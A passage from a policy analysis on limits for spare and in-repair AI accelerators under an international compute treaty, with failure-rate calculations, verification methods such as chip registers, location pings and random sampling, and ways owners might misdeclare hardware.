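A 5 percent pool has 250,000 accelerators and would reach 10^26 operations in 12 days. These times may be overestimates because the assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high. A training job that used 8-bit numbers just as efficiently would need 29 days with the 1 percent pool and six days with the 5 percent pool.

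Companies seldom publish how much computing went into their newest models, so the last two rows of this table are calculated from cluster size, assuming 90 days of training at the same 40 percent efficiency. The gigawatt row uses Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts.

| Training run | Operations | 1% pool (50,000) | 5% pool (250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
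| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 days | 4 days |
| Threshold in the example | 10^26 | 58 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 180 days | 36 days |
| One-gigawatt cluster for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^27 | 4.9 years | 360 days |

The risk from the pool depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A 1 percent pool is nearly harmless if the aim is to stop anyone from secretly keeping up with the largest clusters, since it would need almost five years to do as much computation as a gigawatt cluster does in three months. But if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed amount of training compute, the same pool could exceed the limit in two months, or overnight if the limit is 10^24 FLOP.

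A fixed pool also becomes more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, if the 1 percent pool needs 58 days to train a model this year, it would need 19 days to train an equally capable one next year. Their draft would restrict research partly for this reason.

The draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. The same reasoning with a threshold of 10^26 would allow 1,600 chips, or 0.03 percent of the 5 million. Even if one year were long enough and the chips ran at the slower speed in the example, the largest acceptable pool would be about 7,900 chips, or 0.16 percent, which is less than the roughly 0.7 percent that real failures justify.

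At this threshold, no numerical limit passes both tests for a country of this size. A country's justified spares would stay below 7,900 only if it had fewer than about one million accelerators. A country with more accelerators would have to accept monitoring of its spares or go without some that it needs.

More frequent checks would allow a larger pool. The draft would require each party to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. If inspectors checked spares only that often, a pool of more than about 32,000 accelerators, or 0.6 percent of the example stock, could complete a run of 10^26 operations between checks. If they checked every two weeks, the interval Dean and Larsen suggest for company disclosures, the pool could reach about 207,000, or 4 percent, before such a run became possible. The draft would also allow continuous monitoring of chips at declared sites, which would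 shorten the interval much further if it covered storerooms and repair shops.

### From one cluster to a country

A 1 percent allowance that is reasonable for each owner can add up, across a country, to a cluster the size of those that companies use to train leading models. For one cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the allowance is 1,000 accelerators, which would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A country with 50 such clusters would have 50,000 spare accelerators.

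The sum overstates what the country could do at once, because if the owners are honest, most of the extra machines are broken on any given day. With 22 working spare servers in each of the 50 clusters, the country would have 8,800 usable accelerators, which would take 329 days to reach 10^26. They would also be spread across 50 sites, without the fast links that a large training run normally needs. An owner that wanted a real reserve would have to repair its servers faster than it reported, keep declaring them as broken, and bring the accelerators together.

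A country might evade detection by moving spare chips to undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Fifty thousand H100s would fit into six sites below that size.

Five million is also a low figure for the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents as of January 2026. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be about 10.7 million. This only approximates a national total, because the companies have data centers abroad and other American companies own chips too. For China, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, or about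 a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | 1% pool | Time to 10^26 | 5% pool | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 million | 20,000 | 145 days | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Example | 5 million | 50,000 | 58 days | 250,000 | 12 days |
| Five American companies | 10.7 million | 107,000 | 27 days | 535,000 | 5 days |
| World, January 2026 | 15 million | 150,000 | 19 days | 750,000 | 4 days |

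A 5 percent pool for the five American companies would be a fifth to a half the size of the fleet available to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would now be about 45 million H100-equivalents, and 1 percent would be 450,000. A percentage limit chosen during negotiations could allow several times as many spares by the time the agreement took effect.

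### Percentages, floors, formulas and ceilings

A flat percentage is the easiest rule to write, but it allows small owners too few extra servers. The next table compares three rules with the number of extra servers each cluster needs to cover absences 99 percent of the time, again using the central inputs. Extra servers include those in repair.

| Servers in the cluster | Needed | Flat 1% | 1%, but at least eight | Formula |
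|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 500 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 12,500 | 103 | 125 | 125 | 103 |
| 125,000 | 877 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 880 |

Under the flat rule, an owner of 60 servers gets no spares, while an owner of 125,000 gets 373 more than it needs. A floor of eight servers solves the first problem. It is generous to the smallest owners, but eight servers contain only 64 accelerators.

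Owners could claim the floor many times by registering their servers as many small clusters. The country with 5 million accelerators has 625,000 servers. If their owners registered them as 6,250 clusters of 100 servers, each with a floor of eight spares, the country could have 50,000 spare servers, or 8 percent. To prevent this, the agreement would have to apply the floor once per owner and treat related companies as one owner.

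The formula in the last column comes from the pool calculation for ordinary servers. With *N* servers in the cluster, the allowance is:

0.0065 × *N* + 0.19 × √*N*, rounded up

The first term is the average number of servers out of service, and the second is a margin for days when more are out than average. The allowance falls from about 3 percent of a 60-server cluster to 0.7 percent of a 125,000-server cluster. Negotiators could change the two coefficients for other hardware or when repair records improve.

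Splitting a cluster would also raise the owner's allowance under the formula, though by less than under the floor. The owner of a 12,500-server cluster could declare 25 clusters of 500 and raise its allowance from 103 servers to 200. To prevent this, the agreement could define a cluster by its network and location, so that servers that can replace one another count as one cluster regardless of how the owner declares them.

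An absolute national ceiling does most to limit the danger, because it doesn't rise with the stock. START I set equal ceilings on spare missiles for both sides. Equal ceilings would be harder to agree on here, because the two largest fleets differ greatly in size. A ceiling of 50,000 would be 2.5 percent of China's estimated 2 million H100-equivalents but less than 0.5 percent of the 10.7 million that the five American companies own. China would have more than enough spares in most circumstances, and the American companies would run short.

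If the agreement also caps the total number of accelerators, a percentage limit and an absolute ceiling initially allow the same number of spares. They differ only if the stock can grow, as it could under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which limits training but lets production continue unless the council restricts it. The best approach is probably to combine the formula for each cluster with a national ceiling in H100-equivalents, which negotiators would revise whenever they changed the overall limit. Each government could then divide its ceiling among its companies.

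### Chips that never return

Accelerators that wear out or fail beyond repair need a different rule, and the right one depends on whether factories are still making replacements. If production stopped, an owner that wanted to keep its cluster at full size would have to buy all its replacements in advance. With a loss of 3 percent a year for five years:

0.97^5 = 0.859

About 14 percent of the starting stock would be gone after five years. To end with 5 million working accelerators, a country would have to start with 823,000 extra, or about 5.8 million in total. This assumes that chips in storage fail as often as those in use. If none failed in storage, the country would need 750,000 extra.

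| Permanent loss per year | Reserve for five years | Share of starting stock | Time for the reserve to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 76,000 | 1.5% | 38 days |
| 1% | 258,000 | 4.9% | 11 days |
| 3% | 823,000 | 14% | 3.5 days |

The reserve would be largest in the first year, when almost all of its units would be working and none would be needed yet. A 14 percent reserve is also based on the highest estimate of permanent loss, and the reserve would be a third as large at the central estimate.

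One-for-one replacement requires far fewer spares. If new accelerators take three months to arrive, the owner needs enough spares to cover three months of losses, which is 0.25 percent at the central rate and 0.75 percent at the high one. The nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar rule for centrifuges. The production limits proposed by Scher and colleagues would also allow one-for-one replacement, since they leave room to replace aging chips.

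Their commentary also considers banning the production of new AI chips, in case inspectors can't track them. Under such a ban, the cheapest solution would be to let the clusters shrink. At the central rate, a cluster would lose 5 percent of its accelerators in five years, less than many owners would lose by setting aside a reserve. If governments found this loss unacceptable, they could put the reserve in sealed storage under international control, with one accelerator released for each one destroyed.

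The draft bars owners from salvaging parts of broken or decommissioned hardware without express permission, which could accidentally make the losses much larger. If inspectors applied this rule to the seven working GPUs in a server with one dead one, a loss of 1 percent of GPUs a year could take up to 8 percent of the stock out of use each year, or about a third in five years. Allowing owners to move working GPUs between registered servers would prevent this without increasing the total number of chips.

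Replacements also tend to be faster than the chips they replace. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the B300 now brings in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and that the H100's share has fallen below 10 percent. An owner of H100s may soon be unable to buy more of them. Suppose each replacement is 2.5 times as fast as the old chip. If the owner loses 3 percent of its chips a year and replaces them all, its computing power will grow by about 21 percent in five years with no change in the number of chips. If it loses 1 percent a year, its computing power will grow by about 7 percent.

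Counting in H100-equivalents would prevent this growth but would be awkward for servers that need eight identical GPUs. The owner would have to wait for 20 H100s to fail before installing one server with eight of the faster chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests an alternative, because it would let inspectors restrict how many operations a chip performs per second, so a new chip could run at the speed of the old one. The restriction would have to be hard to remove, because an owner that left the agreement would otherwise get the full speed of every replacement.

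### Idle clusters and breakout

Operators could object that tight limits would leave large clusters idle for lack of a few servers, and that the owner would lose far more than the agreement gained. With an allowance of 0.5 percent, a cluster of 12,500 servers could have 62 extra, but an average of 81 would be out of service. A job that needed all 12,500 would be short of servers about 98 percent of the time.

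That would happen only if the owner refused to change the job. The owner could instead plan for 12,459 servers and have the same protection as before, giving up 0.3 percent of its computing power. In general, an owner with no allowance loses roughly the share that it would have kept as spares. This is less than 1 percent for large server clusters and, under Meta's assumptions, 8.6 percent for clusters of racks. The objection is therefore weak for servers and much stronger for racks, at least until owners can repair racks faster or train on incomplete ones.

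*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centers, suggests that companies and governments will accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If they judge the cost of a spares limit by the same standard, owners of ordinary servers could accept having no allowance, while owners of racks would be close to refusing.

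The opposite worry is breakout, in which a country abandons the agreement and races to build a forbidden system before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout is quicker under any agreement that leaves AI chips in existence. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues still chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI models. They expect strong verification, and governments willing to act on it, to be enough.

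Spares add little to an open breakout. A country ignoring the agreement can use all 5 million of its accelerators, and another 50,000 would add only 1 percent to its computing power. But if the agreement slows down deployed chips, for example by restricting the connections between them, unrestricted spares could be the best training hardware in the country. Any restriction on deployed chips should therefore be applied to spares before they go into storage.

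Covert use is the more serious problem with spares. According to the working draft on monitoring, deterrence requires that the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceed the expected gain. A larger allowance increases the gain and may reduce the chance of getting caught, since inspectors would expect to see more idle machines. The draft leaves open how much hidden computing would be enough to matter, which is the figure negotiators most need to judge whether an allowance is dangerous.

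One could reply that spares are a minor problem compared with undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million, or 22 percent, untraced. Estimates of the hardware smuggled into China range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap 13 times the size of a 5 percent spare pool. With this much uncertainty, the difference between a 1 percent and a 2 percent allowance hardly matters.

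But an agreement would probably reduce that uncertainty, because sales records, inspections and whistleblowers could reveal missing chips. An overly generous allowance would remain in place, and operators could legally use it to stockpile working chips. It therefore makes sense to set the limit on the assumption that the search for undeclared chips will mostly succeed.

### A limit of 1 to 2 percent

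The evidence supports a sub-limit on uninstalled accelerators of 1 to 2 percent of an owner's total. It would cover cold spares, loose GPUs, spare trays, and machines that technicians have removed for repair. Installed accelerators, including hot spares and the working GPUs in an incomplete rack, would count as deployed. Owners with fewer than about 2,000 servers would need more than 1 percent and could use the formula.

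A limit of 1 percent covers a large cluster with central failure rates and repair times. A limit of 2 percent also covers a month with almost three times the usual number of removals, or an owner that can't send chips back to the manufacturer. Both limits are adequate only if factories still replace permanent losses, a shortage on 1 percent of days is acceptable, and failures are mostly independent. They are also based on manufacturer returns taking three weeks, and no operator has published the actual time. If returns took one week, the central case would require about 0.4 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

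If negotiators also exempted installed spares, 1 to 2 percent would still be enough for ordinary servers. Racks in large training jobs would need 4 to 9 percent, depending on how quickly their owners can replace a tray. Failures alone don't justify the 12.5 percent in Meta's preferred layout.

An owner of ordinary servers should have to justify a pool above 2 percent with repair records or evidence of a defective batch. For any cluster of more than about 2,000 servers, a pool above 5 percent is larger than failures would require, even with the highest estimates of both failure rate and repair time. In the country with 5 million accelerators, a 5 percent allowance would permit 250,000 spares and units in repair. If all the accelerators were in 100,000-GPU clusters of ordinary servers, failures would justify about 41,000 of these. The other 209,000 would be a hidden reserve that could perform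 10^26 operations in two weeks.

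## Checking that declared spares and repairs are real

A limit on spares and units in repair does little if an owner can list working accelerators as broken. A broken server looks the same as a working one that is switched off, so an inspector has to compare records from several parties and test a small sample of the hardware.

### How a declaration can mislead

An owner could overstate its failure rate to get a larger allowance, or leave repaired machines on the repair list for weeks after they are ready. It could write off accelerators that still work and use them at another site. It could also run undeclared jobs on its hot spares.

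The declared units might not be there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) alleges that smugglers shipped servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The replicas were meant to deceive the American manufacturer during an audit in August 2025, and some were used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded two people preparing them, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two, who include a co-founder of the manufacturer, are still allegations.

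This trick would be easier in a repair room than in a warehouse of new servers, because nobody expects a broken server to start.

| Misleading declaration | Main checks | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated failure rate | Comparison with the operator's own history; manufacturers' return records | A small overstatement, for about a year |
| Working units listed as in repair | Dates in a serial-number register; surprise tests | Units that someone claims have an occasional fault |
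| Scrapped units that still work | Return of the failed unit before a replacement; witnessed destruction; random tests | A few units in a large store |
| Hot spares running undeclared work | Power and network records | Small jobs, if spares may do other work |
| Replicas in place of real units | Electronic identity checks; opening a sample | Replicas outside the sample |

### Registers and location checks

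A register would list each accelerator's serial number, location and status, with the date of every change. Inspectors could look for contradictions, such as a scrapped chip that turns up in a working server. The register has to track accelerators rather than servers, because technicians move accelerators between servers. It should also use the identity read electronically from the chip, since stickers come off. A dead chip can't be read this way, so an inspector may have to open the unit to check that it contains a real chip.

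Most recent work on tracking chips is about smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends a central system of "ping" location checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A trusted server exchanges signals with the chip and times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometers. This can show that a chip hasn't gone abroad, but not whether it is in the training hall or the repair room next door.

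Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only pings and physical inspections met all four of CSET's criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software did not meet the security criterion. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated.

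That result probably doesn't apply to spares. A chip must have power and a network connection to answer a ping, and Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method gives limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. It would miss the cold spares, loose GPUs and units in transit that a sub-limit is meant to cover. Declaring a chip broken would also excuse it from answering, so if pings made ordinary smuggling harder, false repair declarations would become more attractive. Video can't easily solve these problems, because owners can stage a walkthrough or, as Avellar notes, generate a false feed with AI.

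CSET's advice on record-keeping is more useful here. CSET recommends that one body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands, and that an independent third party run the ping servers. A GPU under repair may go from its owner to the manufacturer and then to a different customer, so it would be easy to lose track of it if the records were split across separate registers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also suggests combining location checks with a central register.

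The technology is still unproven at scale. CSET itself says that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. For example, Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key it uses to identify itself. A cheap device could then use the key to impersonate the chip. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests, and a register of repaired chips would need those differences to persist through years of wear.

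The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, through inspections, company statements or pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though NVIDIA did not put this in writing.

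The bill may be added to the annual defense package. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the bill passes, it will cover exports, so it won't apply to most American spares, which never leave the country.

### Giving up the failed unit

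An agreement could bar a manufacturer from releasing a replacement until the owner hands over the failed unit, much as the nuclear agreement with Iran allowed centrifuges to be replaced only after their failure was confirmed.

The drawback is that the rule would delay some repairs, because NVIDIA sometimes ships the replacement first. Suppose a tenth of removals involve the manufacturer and the rule adds a week to each of those repairs. The average repair time would rise by 0.7 days, and a cluster of 12,500 servers with 1.8 removals per 1,000 servers per day would have 16 more servers out of service. An inspector could avoid most of this delay by sealing the failed unit on site, so that the replacement could leave the factory the same day.

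Scrapped accelerators need a stricter rule. A GPU with worn-out memory may be useless for a large training job but good enough for smaller work, and a server an owner writes off may contain seven sound GPUs. Inspectors should therefore watch the chips themselves being destroyed. At a loss of 1 percent a year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would have about 83 to destroy each month, few enough for a single visit. Chips the manufacturer wants back for study would stay on the register.

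Manufacturers' return records provide a second count of failures that the owner can't edit. These records are less reliable if the manufacturer has a reason to help the owner. In the smuggling case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker of helping to deceive the company's compliance staff. Under a treaty, some manufacturers would also be in the same country as the owners whose returns they record.

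### Comparing failures with the operator's history

Inspectors can check the number of removals without visiting the site. In a 30-day month, a fleet of 2,048 servers with 2.3 removals per 1,000 servers per day should report:

2,048 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 30 = 141 removals

If failures are independent and average 141 a month, the standard deviation is the square root of 141, or about 12. About two-thirds of months should have between 129 and 153 failures. A report of 200 is almost five standard deviations above the average, and a count that high would happen by chance about once in 500,000 months.

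A steady overstatement of 10 percent takes much longer to find.

| Period | Expected removals | Standard deviation | Extra removals reported | Extra, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 141 | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 424 | 21 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 848 | 29 | 85 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 1,696 | 41 | 170 | 4.1 |

The table treats the true rate as known. If inspectors estimated it from one earlier year of records, that estimate would have its own random error, and the surplus after 12 months would be only 2.9 standard deviations. Inspectors would therefore need about a year to be reasonably confident that the surplus was not due to chance.

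A 10 percent overstatement doesn't hide much. At the central failure rate and repair time, it would hide about 3,200 accelerators in a country with 5 million, and those would need almost two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations.

Real counts vary more than the calculation assumes, because operators sometimes remove servers in groups and a faulty driver can raise failures for months. If the standard deviation were twice as large, an inspector watching 50 honest fleets of this size would see a report of 200 about every three months, and would take four times as long to detect a 10 percent overstatement. An unusual month is therefore a reason to visit, but not proof of a false report.

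The monthly count of removals also doesn't measure how long repairs take. If repairs take 3.6 days, about 17 servers should be in repair at a time. An owner that held repaired servers back until the average absence was 7.2 days would have 34 on the list, with the same 141 removals a month. Inspectors also need the return dates, and should check that removals per day multiplied by the average absence equals the number of servers in the repair room.

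Inspectors have to take the expected rate from the operator's own history, because published rates differ by a factor of up to ten with no sign of cheating. If they applied the rate of 6.5 from one of Meta's research clusters to the fleet above, its operator could nearly triple its reported removals without attracting attention. Other operators' records are more useful for setting a server model's allowance than for checking whether one operator's reports are true.

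An operator that knows its first year will become the baseline has a reason to overstate that year's removals. If it reported 212 removals a month instead of 141, the extra 50 percent would look normal from then on. Inspectors should ask for warranty claims, parts invoices and other records that the operator kept for its own purposes before negotiations began. They could also update the baseline every year and let it rise only if the operator explains why. New hardware often becomes more reliable as operators gain experience, so a rate that never fell would be suspicious.

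### Testing a sample

Suppose a storeroom holds 1,000 units that the owner has declared beyond repair, but 5 percent of them work. If an inspector tests *n* units at random, the chance of finding no working unit is about 0.95^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

0.95^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 units

The exact number for 1,000 units is 57, because each broken unit the inspector sets aside raises the share of working units among the rest. If only 1 percent worked, the inspector would have to test 258.

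The size of the store hardly affects how many units inspectors need to sample. A sample of 59 would also be enough for 50,000 units, but 5 percent of that store is 2,500 accelerators. In 12 days, those could perform 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. For large stores, inspectors should therefore base the sample size on the number of working chips they are willing to miss.

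Inspectors should use their own test machine, since an owner could disable a good GPU by altering firmware or removing a part. If the test detected only 80 percent of working GPUs, inspectors would have to increase the sample from 57 to about 71.

The same test would be misleading in an ordinary repair queue, because many servers there still work. If 40 percent of removed servers are healthy, as the estimate for ByteDance suggests, 57 tests would find about 23 working ones even if nobody cheated. A server that really failed can also test as working. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe random failures, such as a cosmic ray changing a value in memory, that testers usually can't reproduce.

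A better check for the repair queue is how long each working unit has been there. A healthy server should pass its tests and leave within a day or two, so one that has waited three weeks needs an explanation. The reason may be innocent, as when Lablup's servers couldn't rejoin its cluster after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed their GPU software licenses, which Lablup says held up training for hours.

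Visits also have to be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move incriminating hardware. The objection is sound and applies equally to storerooms. If a country had 50 sites and each received an unannounced visit every 90 days on average, inspectors would visit one of them about every two days. A government that gathered spares from all 50 sites for a 58-day training run would have to pass about 32 visits with shelves that were empty or stocked with replicas.

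Seals would reduce the work, because inspectors wouldn't need to retest a unit with an intact seal. Technicians at a large cluster need spares almost every day, so each box should have its own seal. With one seal on the whole room, they would have to break it each time they took a spare.

### Spares that run other jobs

Operators have good reasons to use their spares. In Lablup's cluster, single-server jobs often occupied the three spares. Operators also gave such jobs to servers they suspected of being slow, so that the scheduler couldn't choose those servers for the main training run. This kept one server out of the main run the entire time. A list of machines unsuitable for training could therefore be honest even if an inspector found one of them busy.

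Power records would reveal a large reserve at work, but not a small one. Assume that a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 when busy. A cluster of 12,500 servers has about 22 working spares on an average day in the central case:

22 × 8 kilowatts = 176 kilowatts

That is 0.14 percent of the cluster's 125 megawatts, too little to notice on a meter for the whole site. The 544 working spares that a 5 percent allowance could include would add 4.4 megawatts, or 3.5 percent, if they all went from idle to busy. Inspectors would need a meter on each rack or server to detect smaller numbers of busy spares. Network records would help if the spares joined a large training run, because that requires constant traffic between servers. A job that fits on one server could leave little trace in those records.

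If spares may run other work, someone has to check what each job is, because a busy spare isn't in itself evidence of a violation. If spares must stay idle, any sustained power use is a violation, but owners lose useful computing. Counting installed spares as deployed would avoid this choice. An agreement that exempted them would probably have to require them to stay idle, as ByteDance already does with its sleeping standbys.

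### Waivers for defective batches

An honest owner can also exceed its allowance. In the earlier example, a tenth of an owner's 100,000 accelerators came from a defective batch. The 12,500-server cluster normally has about 675 removals a month, give or take 26. The defect would add about 164, an increase that would show up in the first monthly audit.

A waiver should require the serial numbers of the suspect batch, because they allow a simple test of the owner's claim. The batch's accelerators should account for about 232 of the 839 removals if the owner is telling the truth, but only about 84, or 10 percent, if failures were unrelated to the batch. This assumes that staff can trace each removal to one accelerator, which won't always be possible, but the difference is large enough to be visible despite many tracing errors.

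The owner should also provide the manufacturer's confirmation of the fault and hand over failed units from the batch for examination. If the defect is real, other customers with accelerators from the same batch should be seeing the same failures. The waiver would cover the 126 extra servers needed because of the defect, and would end on a fixed date unless the failures continued. Since the owner can't wait months for a decision, inspectors could grant the first 30 days based on the serial numbers alone and ask for the rest of the evidence later.

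A driver bug calls for a shorter waiver. The affected servers need an update, not new chips, so the owner should get extra repair time but no extra hardware.

### Secrecy of failure logs

Most of these checks depend on records that companies keep private. Lablup published summary statistics but withheld its logs, citing contracts, confidentiality and proprietary information about the training work. Detailed logs can reveal when a company trains a model and what software it uses. They can also show that a supplier's newest product is unreliable, which the supplier would not want its customers to know.

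These are good reasons not to publish the logs, but they don't justify withholding them from inspectors. For each removal, an inspector needs the serial numbers, the type of fault, the dates the server left and returned, and where it went, none of which describes the model. The number of removals reveals the cluster's approximate size, but under a cap on chips the owner would already have declared that. Companies can share operating data when they have something to gain. In Lablup's cluster, five organizations shared one monitoring system and together found a storage problem that appeared only at full scale.

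An owner could keep most of its log private and still let inspectors detect later changes. Each day it would send them a hash, a short code calculated from the log that would no longer match if anyone edited the log. The inspectors would later ask to see entries chosen at random. If 5 percent of the entries were false and inspectors could recognize a false one, checking 59 entries would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The hash wouldn't reveal entries that were false when written, so inspectors would still have to compare the sample with the manufacturer's records and the hardware.

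Operators could publish a few averages without waiting for an agreement. The most useful would be the average time manufacturers take to return a repaired part, and publishing it would reveal nothing about anyone's models.
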